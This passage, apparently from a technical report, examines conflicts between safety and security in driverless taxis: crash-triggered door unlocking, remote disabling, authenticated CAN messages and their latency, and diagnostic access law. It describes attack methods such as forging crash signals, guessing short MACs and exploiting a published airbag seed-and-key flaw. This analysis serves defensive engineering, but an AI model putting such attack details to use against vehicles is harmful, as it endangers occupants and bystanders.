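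Giving the inside and outside handles different rules reduces the conflict further. The inside handle works whenever the taxi is stationary, and the outside handle works only for the passenger who booked, or after a crash. Most healthy passengers can then get out whatever the door controller decides. Rescuers still depend on the crash signal, and they matter most when the people inside cannot get out on their own. If the taxi locked its outside handles when it set off and loses power before the unlocking message arrives, the latch may stay locked even if the outside handle is mechanical. The door controller therefore needs either a small energy reserve to finish unlocking or a lock that springs open when the power fails, although a thief could open a parked taxi with such a lock by cutting its power. Staff in the control room could unlock the doors remotely, but the crash may have destroyed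 the mobile connection, and the remote command gives attackers another target.

Requiring two crash signals makes forgery harder. Suppose that, in the invented fleet with 2,000 attacks a year, a second signal confirms 99% of real crashes but only 1% of the false alarms and forgeries. Each year about 9.9 real crashes and 20 false signals then pass, and p rises from 0.5% to about 33%. However, the doors stay locked after one real crash in a hundred. These figures hold only if forging the first signal doesn't make the second easier to forge. If both are unauthenticated messages on the same CAN bus, an attacker can send both. A dedicated wire from the airbag controller to the door controller would stop an attacker who has access only to the bus, but not one who has altered the airbag controller's software.

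Speed conditions rely on thieves usually attacking parked cars. For example, the doors might unlock only if the taxi was moving in the 10 seconds before the crash signal and has since stopped. A thief then can't unlock a parked taxi by jumping on its roof. But the doors also stay locked if a lorry hits the taxi while it waits at the kerb with passengers inside. After a roll-over, the wheels may spin in the air, so that the controller registers the taxi as still moving and keeps the doors locked. And if the speed comes from unauthenticated messages, an attacker can forge it together with the crash signal.

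The remedies work better together. An inside release that always works when the vehicle is stopped lets most passengers get out, so the vehicle can require stronger evidence of a crash before it unlocks the doors from the outside. The hardest remaining case is an unconscious passenger after a crash that destroys one of the sensors or wires. Rescuers must then be able to break a window.

### Stopping a stolen car

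An immobiliser prevents a car from starting without the right key or an equivalent authorisation. Remote disabling goes further and lets the owner or operator send a command that takes away propulsion. The security team for the taxi might write:

*If the operator has reported the taxi stolen, the propulsion controller shall not supply power to the wheels.*

The safety team might write:

*While the taxi is in traffic, the propulsion controller shall not remove propulsion on purpose.*

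The two requirements conflict whenever a stolen taxi is in traffic, which is common. An ordinary immobiliser avoids the conflict by acting only before the journey starts. But if the propulsion controller restarts because of a brief electrical fault at 50 km/h, it may check for authorisation again, receive no response and leave the vehicle without propulsion. It therefore has to keep a record that someone has already authorised the journey.

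The decision is less favourable to acting than it was for the doors. Unlocking a door after a real crash does almost no harm, but cutting propulsion in traffic is dangerous even when the report of theft is true. Let q be the chance that the command is genuine, L the harm that stopping a thief prevents, and H the expected harm of losing propulsion at that place and moment. Since H arises whether or not the command is genuine, disabling is worthwhile only when

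q × L > H.

If H is greater than L, stopping the taxi isn't worthwhile even when q is 1. On a motorway, where a sudden loss of speed could kill someone and L is the price of a car, the taxi should keep moving. In a parking space, H is nearly zero, so modest evidence of theft is enough to justify stopping it. Stopping can also be worthwhile when H is high if the thief is driving at pedestrians, because L then includes their lives.

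A common compromise is to let a stolen car keep moving until it next stops, then prevent it from restarting. But it may next stop in the middle of a junction, or in a queue that reaches back over a railway line. Slowing the car gradually gives traffic behind more time to react, though the car can still end up in a live lane. A better option for a driverless taxi is to drive itself to a safe place before disabling itself. This works if the thief is only sitting in the taxi, but not if the thief has taken over the driving software. Stopping a vehicle after a suspected attack also has its own dangers.

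Remote disabling also gives attackers a new target. Pike and colleagues point out that weaknesses in a car's mobile connection are particularly hazardous, because anyone with access to the phone network may be able to exploit them and because the connection unit needs access to critical systems for emergency services. An attacker who takes over the operator's server could disable every taxi in the city during rush hour, whereas a thief who fakes a crash signal opens only one. A check inside each taxi that refuses the command in traffic would limit the damage, as long as the server cannot override it. The attacker could still keep all the parked taxis from starting, which would be expensive for the operator but much less likely to injure anyone.

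## Can sensor data be authenticated without delaying the vehicle's reaction?

Authenticating sensor data conflicts with safety only if it makes the vehicle exceed its latency budget, the time allowed between a physical event and the vehicle's reaction. This time is divided among the steps in between. At 100 km/h, each 10 milliseconds of delay means the vehicle travels about 28 cm farther before it reacts.

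Suppose the driverless taxi's district includes a fast road where it drives at 100 km/h, and a crate is lying in its lane. The safety team allows 340 ms from the moment the camera could see the crate until the brakes reach full force. The taxi covers about 9.4 metres in that time. With invented but plausible worst-case numbers, the budget might look like this:

| Step | Without authentication (ms) | With authentication (ms) |
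|---|---|---|
| The camera takes its next image | 50 | 50 |
| The image travels to the perception computer | 5 | 5.1 |
| The perception computer recognises the crate | 100 | 100 |
| The result waits for the next planning cycle | 10 | 10 |
| The computer plans, and sends a braking message at the end of the cycle | 10 | 10 |
| The message crosses the CAN bus | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| The brake controller checks the message | 0 | 0.2 |
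| The brake controller acts in its own next cycle | 5 | 5 |
| The brakes build up force | 150 | 150 |
| **Total** | **333.2** | **336.6** |

Authenticating sensor data adds 3.4 ms to the taxi's reaction time, during which it travels about 9 cm. The taxi still reacts within its time limit, so the safety and security requirements do not conflict here. Most of the extra time comes from sending more bytes over the bus, not from cryptography.

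A dedicated circuit computes the message authentication code (MAC) in 0.2 ms, which fits in the 10 ms cycle even when planning takes 9 ms, so it adds nothing to the total. Computing the MAC in software could overrun the cycle by 1 ms, as in the earlier example of the crowded junction. The message would then wait for the next cycle, so braking would start 10 ms later and the total would rise to 346.6 ms, which exceeds the budget.

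### How the braking message is protected

AUTOSAR, an alliance of vehicle and software companies, publishes a widely used method called Secure Onboard Communication. According to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), the sender computes a MAC from the message's identifier, its data and the full freshness value. It attaches the MAC to the message, usually with part of the freshness value, and then increases its counter. The receiver works out what the full freshness value should be, computes its own MAC and compares it with the one it received.

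The full MAC has 128 bits, or 16 bytes, but an ordinary CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, so the sender transmits only part of the MAC. AUTOSAR's Profile 1 uses 24 bits of the MAC and 8 bits of the freshness value. Profile 3, which AUTOSAR specifies for CAN, uses 28 bits of the MAC and 4 bits of the freshness value. In both profiles, authentication takes up 4 of the 8 bytes.

A shorter freshness value makes it easier for the receiver to lose synchronisation, because each message carries only the last few bits of the counter and the receiver has to infer the rest from messages it has already received. If a braking message arrives every 10 ms, an 8-bit value repeats after 2.56 seconds and a 4-bit value after 160 ms. A brake controller that misses messages for longer than that may infer the wrong counter and reject genuine messages until it resynchronises. AUTOSAR lets the receiver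 try further freshness values after a failed check, up to a set limit, but each attempt adds delay.

A control unit that has just restarted may have neither the current counter nor a session key, a temporary key for the current trip. The taxi can normally fetch both before it sets off. *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) measured a related start-up step, in which programs in a car prove their identity to each other. It found a mean cryptographic overhead of 1.7 ms with 660 programs emulated on one computer, and its full scheme delayed start-up by at most a few hundred milliseconds. A driver would hardly notice that delay when setting off, but if the perception computer restarts at 100 km/h, the taxi travels another 8 metres without new braking demands during an extra 300 ms.

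### What a second message costs on the CAN bus

If the braking message already uses all 8 bytes, the MAC must be sent in a separate message. AUTOSAR allows the sender to put the original data in one message and the MAC and freshness value in another. The brake controller can't verify the demand until both have arrived.

To calculate the worst case, engineers need to know how long each message occupies the bus. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) gives the maximum length of a CAN message with a short identifier as 55 bits plus 10 for each byte of data. At 500,000 bits per second, a message with 8 bytes of data takes at most 0.27 ms and one with 4 bytes takes at most 0.19 ms.

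Messages also have to wait for each other. When several are ready, the one with the highest priority goes first, but it can't interrupt a message that is already on the bus. The worst-case response time R of a message is

R = J + w + C

Here J is the longest time the sender takes to put the message in the queue, w is the longest wait in the queue, and C is the transmission time. The wait is

w = B + Σ ⌈(w + Jₖ + τ) / Tₖ⌉ × Cₖ

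B is the time needed to send the longest lower-priority message that may already be on the bus. The sum runs over all messages k with higher priority, where Tₖ is the time between two copies of message k and τ is the time needed to send one bit. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, which gives the number of copies of message k that can go first. Since w appears on both sides, engineers start with w = B, calculate the right-hand side, and repeat with the new value until it stops changing.

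Suppose ten messages have priority over the taxi's braking message. Two of them repeat every 5 ms and eight every 20 ms, and all carry 8 bytes. J is zero throughout to keep the example simple.

Without authentication, the braking message may wait for one lower-priority message and one copy of each of the ten others:

w = 0.27 + 10 × 0.27 = 2.97 ms

R = 2.97 + 0.27 = 3.24 ms

With authentication, every sender adds a second message with 4 bytes, directly below the first in priority. Each pair takes 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.46 ms. The brake controller needs the second braking message, which waits for the ten pairs and for the first braking message:

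w = 0.27 + 10 × 0.46 + 0.27 = 5.14 ms

This is longer than 5 ms, so the two most frequent pairs are due again and also go first:

w = 5.14 + 2 × 0.46 = 6.06 ms

R = 6.06 + 0.19 = 6.25 ms

The extra messages increase the braking demand's time on the bus by 70% and its worst-case response time by 93%. On an idle bus, the demand would take 0.46 ms instead of 0.27 ms, so a test with little traffic would not show most of the delay.

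This calculation is enough only if the bus has sent everything of equal or higher priority before the next braking message is due. Here that takes 6.25 ms, and the next braking message is due after 10 ms. On a busier bus, a later copy of a message can wait longer than the first. Davis and colleagues showed that the standard 1994 analysis overlooked this. In their three-message example, the old method gave a worst case of 3 ms for a message with a 3.25 ms deadline, but the true worst case was 3.5 ms. Car makers had used tools based on the old method for years. Adding MACs to an existing network increases the load on the bus and makes this error more likely to matter.

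The team can often avoid the second message. If the braking demand fits into 4 bytes, the MAC and freshness value fit in the same message, which takes only 0.08 ms longer. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, carries up to 64 bytes per message, which leaves room for a longer MAC.

### How long does it take to guess a short MAC?

A random guess at a 24-bit MAC has a 1 in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) chance of being right. An attacker who sends 1,000 guesses a second needs about 4.7 hours on average to succeed. The 28-bit MAC of Profile 3 raises this to about three days, and a 64-bit MAC to more than 500 million years. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST generally considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing, and leaves shorter MACs to the judgement of a security expert.

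These averages can understate or overstate the risk. If the receiver tries three freshness values for each message, each forgery has three chances of being accepted, and the average time to a successful forgery falls from 4.7 hours to about 1.6. An attacker who can reach 1,000 taxis at once would succeed in one of them after about 17 seconds on average. A single forged braking demand does little harm if a genuine one replaces it 10 ms later, but a single forged message is enough to unlock the doors.

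Limiting the number of failed checks helps. At ten a second, guessing a 24-bit MAC takes about 19 days on average. But if the controller ignores all braking messages once it reaches the limit, an attacker can block the genuine ones by sending ten bad ones. (What the controller should do after a failed check is part of resolving the conflict.)

### Measured delays inside the vehicle

Cameras produce far more data than a CAN bus can carry. An image with 2 million pixels and 12 bits per pixel takes up 3 megabytes, so a MAC adds little to its size, but the computer has to process the whole image to calculate the MAC. A processor that can authenticate 300 megabytes a second would need 10 ms. The delay also depends on how much data each MAC covers. If there is one MAC for the whole image, the receiver cannot trust any of it until the last byte arrives, whereas a MAC for each packet lets it check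 packets as they arrive.

MACsec, a security protocol for Ethernet networks, works packet by packet. Neighbouring devices agree on session keys when the vehicle powers on. In *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN*, Wiemer and Wagner (2026) say MACsec protects traffic at line rate, meaning as fast as the cable delivers the data. They also note that AUTOSAR's method takes more work to set up as the number of protected signals grows, and that manufacturers are approaching the limit of what they can configure by hand.

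The delay MACsec adds depends on whether the vehicle has suitable hardware. Blåberg Kristoffersson (2022), in *Zero Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Networks Utilizing Automotive Ethernet*, ran MACsec and a similar protocol, IPsec, in software on a test bench modelled on the network of an autonomous truck. Neither increased latency substantially, but both used many processor cycles, and the thesis concludes that production vehicles may need cryptographic hardware. In the taxi, the same processor may also have to recognise obstacles, so the extra load could delay perception, which a test of network latency alone would miss. Scalone, in *Evolution of In-Vehicle Communication Systems*, notes that few researchers have tested MACsec on real automotive hardware.

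*CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a way to restrict senders on CAN and CAN FD without adding any bytes to messages. A filter in a control unit's bus hardware lets the unit send only messages on an approved list, and no more often than the design allows. The filter added at most 6.25 microseconds of delay, about the time a typical CAN bus takes to send three bits. It could stop a hacked door controller from sending braking messages but, unlike a MAC, would not stop a passenger who plugs in a device without the filter.

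### Signatures between vehicles

Vehicles can also warn each other by radio, for example about hard braking. Two cars that have never communicated before have no shared secret key, so the sender uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with the sender's public key. The receiver needs the complete signature to check it, so the sender can't shorten it the way it could shorten a MAC. The usual method today, ECDSA, produces 64-byte signatures. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA, and the post-quantum methods meant to replace it produce much longer signatures.

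Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, simulated cars at a city junction that each broadcast ten messages a second to a roadside receiver. Of the three post-quantum methods they considered, only Falcon-512 fitted into the radio messages. Dilithium-2 missed the limit of 2,481 bytes by just 14 bytes, even when the sender left out its certificate. These are the results for ECDSA and Falcon-512 with a clear line of sight:

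| | ECDSA | Falcon-512 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature size | 64 bytes | 666 bytes |
| Mean delay | about 52 ms | about 52 ms |
| Longest delay | 101 ms | 193–199 ms |
| Messages delivered, 10 vehicles per km | 94.9% | 92.8% |
| Messages delivered, 20 vehicles per km | 95.4% | 79.9% |

The mean delays are the same because messages spend most of that time waiting for their sender's turn on the radio channel, which comes every 100 ms. The worst cases differ because a large message sometimes misses its turn and waits for the next one, which happened to fewer than 1% of delivered messages. Even ECDSA's slowest messages slightly exceeded the industry standard's 100 ms limit for delivery.

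Lost messages are a bigger problem than late ones. With Falcon-512 and 20 vehicles per kilometre, one message in five never arrived. After a loss, the receiver waits another 100 ms for the next message, and in that time a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Abrar and colleagues use 90% delivery as the threshold for safety, which Falcon-512 met only in the lightest traffic. Neither method met it at any distance when buildings blocked the line of sight, which is when a radio warning is most useful because the cameras can't see the other car.

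They also conclude that computing the signatures adds negligible delay. But they started timing each message after it was signed and stopped before its signature was checked, so their figures can't support this conclusion. The simulation also left out a mechanism that the radio standard requires for breaking up repeated collisions between messages, so real delivery rates may differ.

### Random delays and the worst case

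If a cryptographic calculation takes slightly longer when a bit of the key is 1, an attacker who times it often enough can work out the key. One defence against this kind of side-channel attack is to add a random delay to each calculation, so that the running time reveals less.

No budget can guarantee that the taxi brakes soon enough unless the random delay has an upper limit, and the budget has to allow for that limit rather than the average delay. For example, suppose the perception computer adds a random delay of up to 2 ms, with every value equally likely. After 9 ms of planning and 0.2 ms for the MAC, only 0.8 ms of the 10 ms cycle remains. The message misses its cycle 60% of the time, and in those cases it goes out 10 ms late.

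A smaller delay might leave the vehicle enough time to react, but it also protects less. An attacker can average out random delays by taking more measurements, and the number needed grows roughly with the square of the delays' spread. Making the attack take 100 times as long therefore requires about ten times the spread.

Code that takes the same time for every key and message avoids this conflict, but it doesn't help against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption instead of execution time. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* mentions varying the chip's clock frequency as a defence against such attacks, and adds that this changes the hardware's properties, so safety engineers have to assess the effects and update the safety case. The timing analysis must also assume the slowest clock. If the frequency can fall to 80% of normal, a calculation can take 25%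 longer.

Some algorithms have variable running times even without an added delay. ML-DSA-44, the standardised version of Dilithium-2, produces candidate signatures until one passes a test, and the number of attempts is random. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports that signing took 2.3 times as long as checking on average in 200 trials. The reported spread was 60% of the average for signing and 20% for checking, so the average is a poor guide to how much time to reserve for signing.

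### Does a MAC make the checksum unnecessary?

In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess agree with Kriaa that a MAC can replace the safety checksum. Removing the checksum would be useful on a CAN bus, where the MAC and freshness value leave 4 bytes for data and a one-byte checksum takes a quarter of that.

The claim can't apply to the checksum built into the CAN bus. The bus hardware adds 15 check bits to every message, and if a receiver finds an error, the sender automatically transmits the message again. Software checks the MAC only after the hardware has accepted the message, so a failed MAC check can't trigger this retransmission. Nasri, Gujarati and Brandenburg point out that retransmission makes the bus very tolerant of electromagnetic interference but affects its timing unpredictably. In the taxi's network, each error can add up to 0.33 ms,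 and the second message for the MAC is one more that interference can corrupt.

The claim is more plausible for the checksum in the taxi's safety requirement, which software adds to the data. An 8-bit checksum misses about one in 256 randomly corrupted messages, and a 24-bit MAC misses about one in 16.8 million. A well-chosen checksum always catches some common errors, such as a single flipped bit, whereas a MAC catches them only with very high probability, but this difference is tiny in practice.

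The more serious problem is that the MAC doesn't cover the whole path from the planning program to the brakes. Suppose the planning program requests full braking and adds a checksum, but a memory fault changes the request to zero before the communication software computes the MAC. The MAC is then valid for the wrong data, and only the checksum reveals the error. A fault can also corrupt the request at the receiving end, after the MAC is checked but before the brakes are applied. AUTOSAR's method also has an optional override that passes on messages even if they fail authentication. While it is active, the MAC protects against neither attacks nor errors.

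The checksum also helps the brake controller distinguish a fault, such as a loose connector, from an attack. If both the checksum and the MAC fail, the data was probably corrupted. If only the MAC fails, the cause may be a forgery, a wrong key or a counter that is out of step.

A MAC can therefore replace the software checksum if it covers the whole path from the planning program to the braking program, and if engineers develop the cryptographic software and hardware to the same integrity level as the checksum. That level is D for braking, so keeping a one-byte checksum may well be cheaper. The two mechanisms can still share some bits, because AUTOSAR allows a counter already in the data to serve as part of the freshness value. The brake controller still needs its 50 ms timeout, since a MAC can't reveal that messages have stopped coming.

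### Genuine data about a deceptive scene

A valid MAC shows that the sender had the right key and that nobody without the key has changed the data since. Whether this identifies a particular sensor depends on who else has the key. If the camera, the perception computer and a display all share one, a hacked display can send images that appear to come from the camera. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) reports that neither MACsec nor its CAN counterpart, CANsec, guarantees the origin of messages with several receivers. Separate keys for each pair of devices would solve this, but the sender would then have to compute and send a MAC for each receiver.

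MACsec also protects each cable separately. An intermediate control unit checks each image it receives and protects it again for the next cable, so an attacker who controls the unit can change the image between these steps. If attackers have altered the camera's software, the camera can also send false images with valid MACs.

Even with perfect keys and an unaltered camera, authentication starts only after light has reached the sensor. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera records it correctly and the MAC is valid. The same is true if an attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar and it measures an obstacle that isn't there. Light carries no key, so the sensor has nothing to verify. (Attackers can use such objects to make a vehicle stop.)

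The taxi has to compare its evidence instead, for example by checking whether the lidar also detects the pedestrian or whether the pedestrian still appears in the next images. This helps against attacks that fool one sensor or last only a moment, but a cardboard figure may pass both tests. Waiting for more images also delays the taxi's reaction. At 30 images a second, two more images add 67 ms, about 20 times the authentication delay in the taxi's budget. At 100 km/h, the taxi travels almost 1.9 metres in that time.

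## Who should have diagnostic access to the vehicle, and on what conditions?

Diagnostic access is the ability to read from, test, command or reprogram a vehicle's control units for repair and inspection. Mechanics need it to keep vehicles safe, but an attacker with the same access could operate the brakes or load altered software. For the driverless taxi, the safety team might require that any competent workshop can test the brakes, while the security team might require that nobody can operate them without authorisation. The taxi can meet both requirements if it can tell an authorised mechanic from anyone else. It is harder to decide who grants the authorisation, and what a workshop must do, disclose and pay to get it.

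### Repairs that need diagnostic access

When a control unit detects a fault, it stores a code that shows the mechanic where to look. *Analysis of the DoIP Protocol for Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists other uses of diagnostics over a vehicle's life. Factories use diagnostics to activate software and find broken sensors. Workshops use them to clear fault codes, read values such as temperatures, test safety-relevant functions and change a control unit's settings or software.

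Some repairs can't be completed without diagnostic access. *Victory for Belron company Carglass Germany and ATU*, from the IAAF, a British trade federation for the independent repair market, gives the example of driver-assistance systems that need recalibration after a windscreen replacement. If a camera behind the new windscreen points 1 degree too far to one side, it misplaces an object 50 metres ahead by about 87 cm. A pedestrian in the lane may then seem to be standing on the kerb. Because the camera isn't broken, the vehicle may not store a fault code. A workshop that can fit the glass but can't start the calibration may return an unsafe vehicle to its owner.

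Once the manufacturer has revalidated a software correction, workshops also install it in vehicles that can't receive it over the air. When a vehicle is scrapped, its unused airbags and belt tensioners contain explosive charges that could injure a worker. Dismantlers can remove the charges by hand or fire them through the diagnostic port.

### What a diagnostic tool can request

Most manufacturers use a protocol called Unified Diagnostic Services. The mechanic's tool sends a request, and the control unit either carries it out or refuses with an error code. Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025), in *From ECU to VSOC*, list 27 standard services and point out that the high degree of control they give makes them attractive to attackers. The table shows a few of them, with examples of how a mechanic might use them and an attacker misuse them:

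| Service | Use in a workshop | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read fault codes | Find the faulty part | Learn how the vehicle is built |
| Control inputs and outputs | Open a brake valve to test it | Open the valve on the road |
| Start a routine | Calibrate a camera | Calibrate it against the wrong target |
| Control communication | Silence a unit while loading software | Suppress braking messages |
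| Reset | Restart a unit after a repair | Restart it at 50 km/h |
| Download and transfer data | Install a correction | Install altered software |

A control unit starts in a default session, which needs no authentication. According to *Diagnostic Communication and Visual System based on Vehicle UDS Protocol* (2022), manufacturers decide which services are available there and which require another session. To stay in another session, a diagnostic tool has to keep sending a message that it is still connected. If someone unplugs the tool, the control unit returns to the default session.

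Manufacturers don't always lock the right diagnostic services. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) cites Han and colleagues, who found that permitted services could make certain vehicles move or stop suddenly while driving. A stronger lock on the other services would not have helped, because an attacker could use the permitted ones without unlocking anything.

### From shared secrets to certificates

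The older way to unlock restricted services is called seed and key. The control unit sends the tool a number, the seed. The tool uses a secret to compute a reply, the key, and the control unit does the same calculation and compares the results. A fresh random seed each time prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply.

Diagnostic access control fails if an attacker obtains the secret it relies on. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) analyses a representative design in which each vehicle has its own message authentication keys, held in a security chip, but all vehicles of the same type share one diagnostic secret, stored in the gateway's software. An attacker who extracts that secret from one gateway, perhaps bought from a scrapyard, can unlock diagnostic access to every vehicle of that type.

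A shared secret is convenient because a tool that stores it can unlock any vehicle of that type without an internet connection. If each vehicle had its own secret, the tool would have to store all of them or get the right one from the manufacturer's server. So with seed and key, better security tends to make workshops more dependent on the manufacturer.

Certificates reduce this dependence. A certificate is a digitally signed statement of who holds a particular public key and what they may do. The tool presents its certificate, and the control unit checks the manufacturer's signature on it, then sends a random challenge. The tool signs the challenge with its own private key, which never leaves the tool. The vehicle stores only public keys, so an attacker who takes a gateway apart can't use the keys inside to unlock others. The certificate can also limit the tool to certain services, a single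 vehicle or a few hours.

Yekta and colleagues put authentication requests at up to several hundred bytes. Sending 700 bytes takes about 100 ordinary CAN messages, or roughly 30 ms on an idle bus, which would be a serious delay for a braking demand but doesn't matter in a workshop. Expired certificates are a more practical problem, because the vehicle needs the correct date to reject them and may have lost it if its battery was flat. The manufacturer also needs a way to withdraw the certificate of a stolen tool, and the vehicle has to receive notice of the withdrawal.

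Authentication at the start of a session doesn't protect the commands that follow. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* describes an attack by Kurachi and colleagues, who placed a device between the diagnostic tool and the control unit. The device let the genuine tool authenticate itself, then blocked its messages and sent its own requests, which the control unit accepted. Each later command also needs a message authentication code to prevent this.

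### An airbag controller that accepted the textbook key

ISO 26021 defines how a dismantler's tool can fire the pyrotechnic charges in a scrapped vehicle through its diagnostic port. Dismantlers handle many makes, so a common method lets them use one tool for all of them. The method also requires the airbag controller to have a function that fires the airbags without a crash.

Dürrwang, Braun and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancement of Automotive Penetration Testing with Threat Analyses Results*, examined how well one manufacturer had protected this function. They bought the airbag controller as a spare part and connected resistors in place of the charges. Using only the diagnostic interface, they unlocked the controller and measured the electrical pulse that would have fired an airbag.

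The controller used seed and key. The manufacturer had built the standard's example of how to compute the key into a production unit, so the secret was in a document that anyone could buy. The seed was also weak, because one of its two bytes always held the version number of the standard, which left only 256 possible seeds.

INCIBE's *CVE-2017-14937* (2017), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database entry for this flaw, adds that the controller did not limit the number of attempts. At ten attempts a second, someone could try all 256 possibilities in 26 seconds. A limit would have slowed an attacker who was guessing, but not one who had read the standard. The entry also records that at least one manufacturer thought the standard required a key that a tool could calculate directly. If so, the manufacturer took the need for compatibility as a reason not to keep the key secret.

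The flaw affects unspecified passenger cars from 2014 onwards, when the ignition is on and the speed is below 6 km/h. These conditions show how safety and security came into conflict. The two requirements might read:

*If the vehicle is being scrapped, the airbag controller shall fire the charges on a diagnostic command.*

*If anyone may be inside the vehicle, the airbag controller shall not fire the charges on a diagnostic command.*

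The requirements seem compatible because nobody should be sitting in a car while a dismantler scraps it, but the controller could not directly detect whether the car was in a scrapyard. It required only a correct key, the ignition to be on and a low speed, and a car waiting at a red light meets the last two conditions. Dürrwang and colleagues found that the controller read the speed from a single network message. It also had connections for seat-occupancy and seat-belt signals but did not use them to check whether the car was empty.

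INCIBE lists the severity as 4.7 out of 10, or "medium", although an airbag that deploys unexpectedly can seriously injure someone who is leaning forward. That scoring system rates the effects on data and computer systems, not the injuries that a TARA would also count. The attacker first needs access to the car's internal network or diagnostic port, which makes an attack less likely but isn't a great obstacle for a taxi passenger.

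The experiment shows that this controller would send the firing pulse on a test bench. Dürrwang and colleagues did not fire an airbag in a car or test every make. Because the example came from an international standard, they suspected that several manufacturers had the same problem. In one of the vehicles they examined, the gateway also let them open a diagnostic session for safety systems at motorway speed.

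They recommend established cryptography with a 128-bit key, a delay after failed attempts, and a further check on the situation using signals that are hard to forge. The standard already allowed a separate wire between the diagnostic port and the airbag controller. They argue that if this wire had been mandatory, a message on the CAN bus alone would not have been enough.

### What changed in the 2022 edition

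The second edition of the standard, which BSI published as *Road vehicles* (2022), replaces the 2008 and 2009 documents. It merges four parts into one, supports diagnostics over internet protocols, and includes requirements for credential-based authentication between the dismantler's tool and the vehicle. This authentication lets a manufacturer protect the function much better than before, but it is optional. Seed and key remains in the standard, and the list of main changes does not mention a longer key.

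Stronger protection also creates a safety problem for dismantlers. According to the introduction to the new edition, tools without the security functions cannot work with controllers that use them. A dismantler may need valid credentials for a 20-year-old car whose manufacturer no longer exists. If nobody can issue them, workers have to remove the charges by hand. Manufacturers could avoid this by arranging for an independent body to issue credentials after they stop doing so.

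### The secure gateway before the Court of Justice

Fiat Chrysler placed a "secure gateway" between the diagnostic port and the rest of the vehicle's network. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-296/22, *Sentenza della Corte (Ottava Sezione)* (2023), both authorised and independent repairers needed the company's permission to clear fault codes, calibrate systems, activate components or write data. They had to register with the company, log in to its server with personal details, pay for a subscription and connect their tool to the server over the internet.

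The independent repair chain ATU and windscreen specialist Carglass sued the carmaker FCA Italy in Cologne. They relied on Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which obliges manufacturers to give independent operators "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory" access to diagnostic information. Their claim did not cover complete reprogramming of control units. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023), FCA Italy answered that it needed its conditions on access to meet cybersecurity law, particularly UN Regulation 155. This argument had some basis, because the UN regulation's annex sets requirements for diagnostic messages.

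On 5 October 2023 the Court ruled for the repairers. Manufacturers could not impose conditions that Regulation 2018/858 did not contain, including compulsory registration or a server connection. The Court gave several reasons:

- The regulation limited access to reading while the vehicle was moving, so repairers had to be able to do more when it was stationary.
- It set special conditions for security functions and for reprogramming, which implied that manufacturers could not add conditions elsewhere.
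- Manufacturers free to choose their own conditions could make independent repair impossible in practice, which would harm competition.
- Regulation 155 leaves regional and national laws on access to vehicles unaffected.

The Court also reasoned that manufacturers must ensure safety when they design and build the vehicle, not at the expense of other businesses. *ECJ decision* (2023), by Osborne Clarke, the law firm that represented the repairers, calls this "security by design". This is incomplete as engineering advice, because a gateway is part of the design, and if it opens for every generic tool, it also opens for a passenger who has bought one. Any design that distinguishes the mechanic from the passenger needs some way to issue credentials, and the Court had just ruled out the usual ways.

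The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the Court did not explain which security measures manufacturers could still use. *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways*, by the law firm Noerr, reports that some in the industry read the ruling as a ban on any measure that made independent access even slightly harder. AFCAR, an alliance representing independent businesses, welcomed the ruling as an important step for competition, according to Autopromotec's *Court Case ECJ ruling Carglass/ATU vs. FCA on secure gateways* (2023).

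### Europe's new conditions for access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) has set out the permitted measures since 23 June 2026. Its recitals acknowledge that the earlier rules on access did not take cybersecurity sufficiently into account and kept manufacturers from protecting vehicles effectively. A new Appendix 4 to the access rules allows stricter checks for operations that change more:

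| Kind of access | Who may have to authenticate | Connection to the manufacturer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fault codes or the vehicle's identification number; reading and clearing data that emissions rules open to any tool | Nobody | None |
| Automatic monitoring that only reads data | The tool and its maker | Once, to obtain credentials |
| Testing parts, clearing other fault codes, resetting values, most calibration | Also the workshop | Once, to obtain credentials |
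| Setting up a new component, changing a control unit's configuration | Also the workshop | Continuous during the work |
| Reprogramming, pairing a replacement part with the vehicle | Also the individual employee | Continuous during the work |

These are upper limits, so a manufacturer may ask for less. Its measures must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not treat independent workshops more strictly than its own dealers or charge for enabling access through the vehicle's own connections. Under these rules, FCA could require a login for many repairs but could not sell the subscription that went with it. The distinction is sensible because a login can help trace misuse, while a fee does not improve security.

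The table simplifies the boundaries. Calibration needs a continuous connection if the manufacturer has to validate values that are subject to legal requirements, or if the tool needs data about an individual part from the server. The employee doesn't have to authenticate if the tool's maker confirms, from an independent audit within the last three years, that the workshop can identify whoever did the work. The appendix also appears to group reading individual data values with testing parts, with an exception for periodic inspections, so a mechanic may have to authenticate the workshop just to see a sensor's current reading.

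The diagnostic tool connects to the vehicle manufacturer's server through the toolmaker's server. The toolmaker verifies the workshop's identity and passes on only a pseudonym, so that the vehicle manufacturer cannot easily monitor its competitors' business. To make changes to a vehicle, a workshop may have to show that it runs a legitimate automotive business and has liability insurance of at least €1 million for injuries and €500,000 for property damage. These requirements seem reasonable for someone who repairs other people's brakes, but they could exclude owners who want to repair their own cars.

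Credentials are normally valid for at least 30 days, but the manufacturer can limit them to 24 hours if the work changes the vehicle. It can also limit them to one vehicle. If a single connection is enough, the tool must work offline afterwards. A mechanic can then obtain credentials in the morning and later test the brakes of a vehicle stranded without mobile coverage, but may be unable to reprogram the vehicle there.

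### Suspending access

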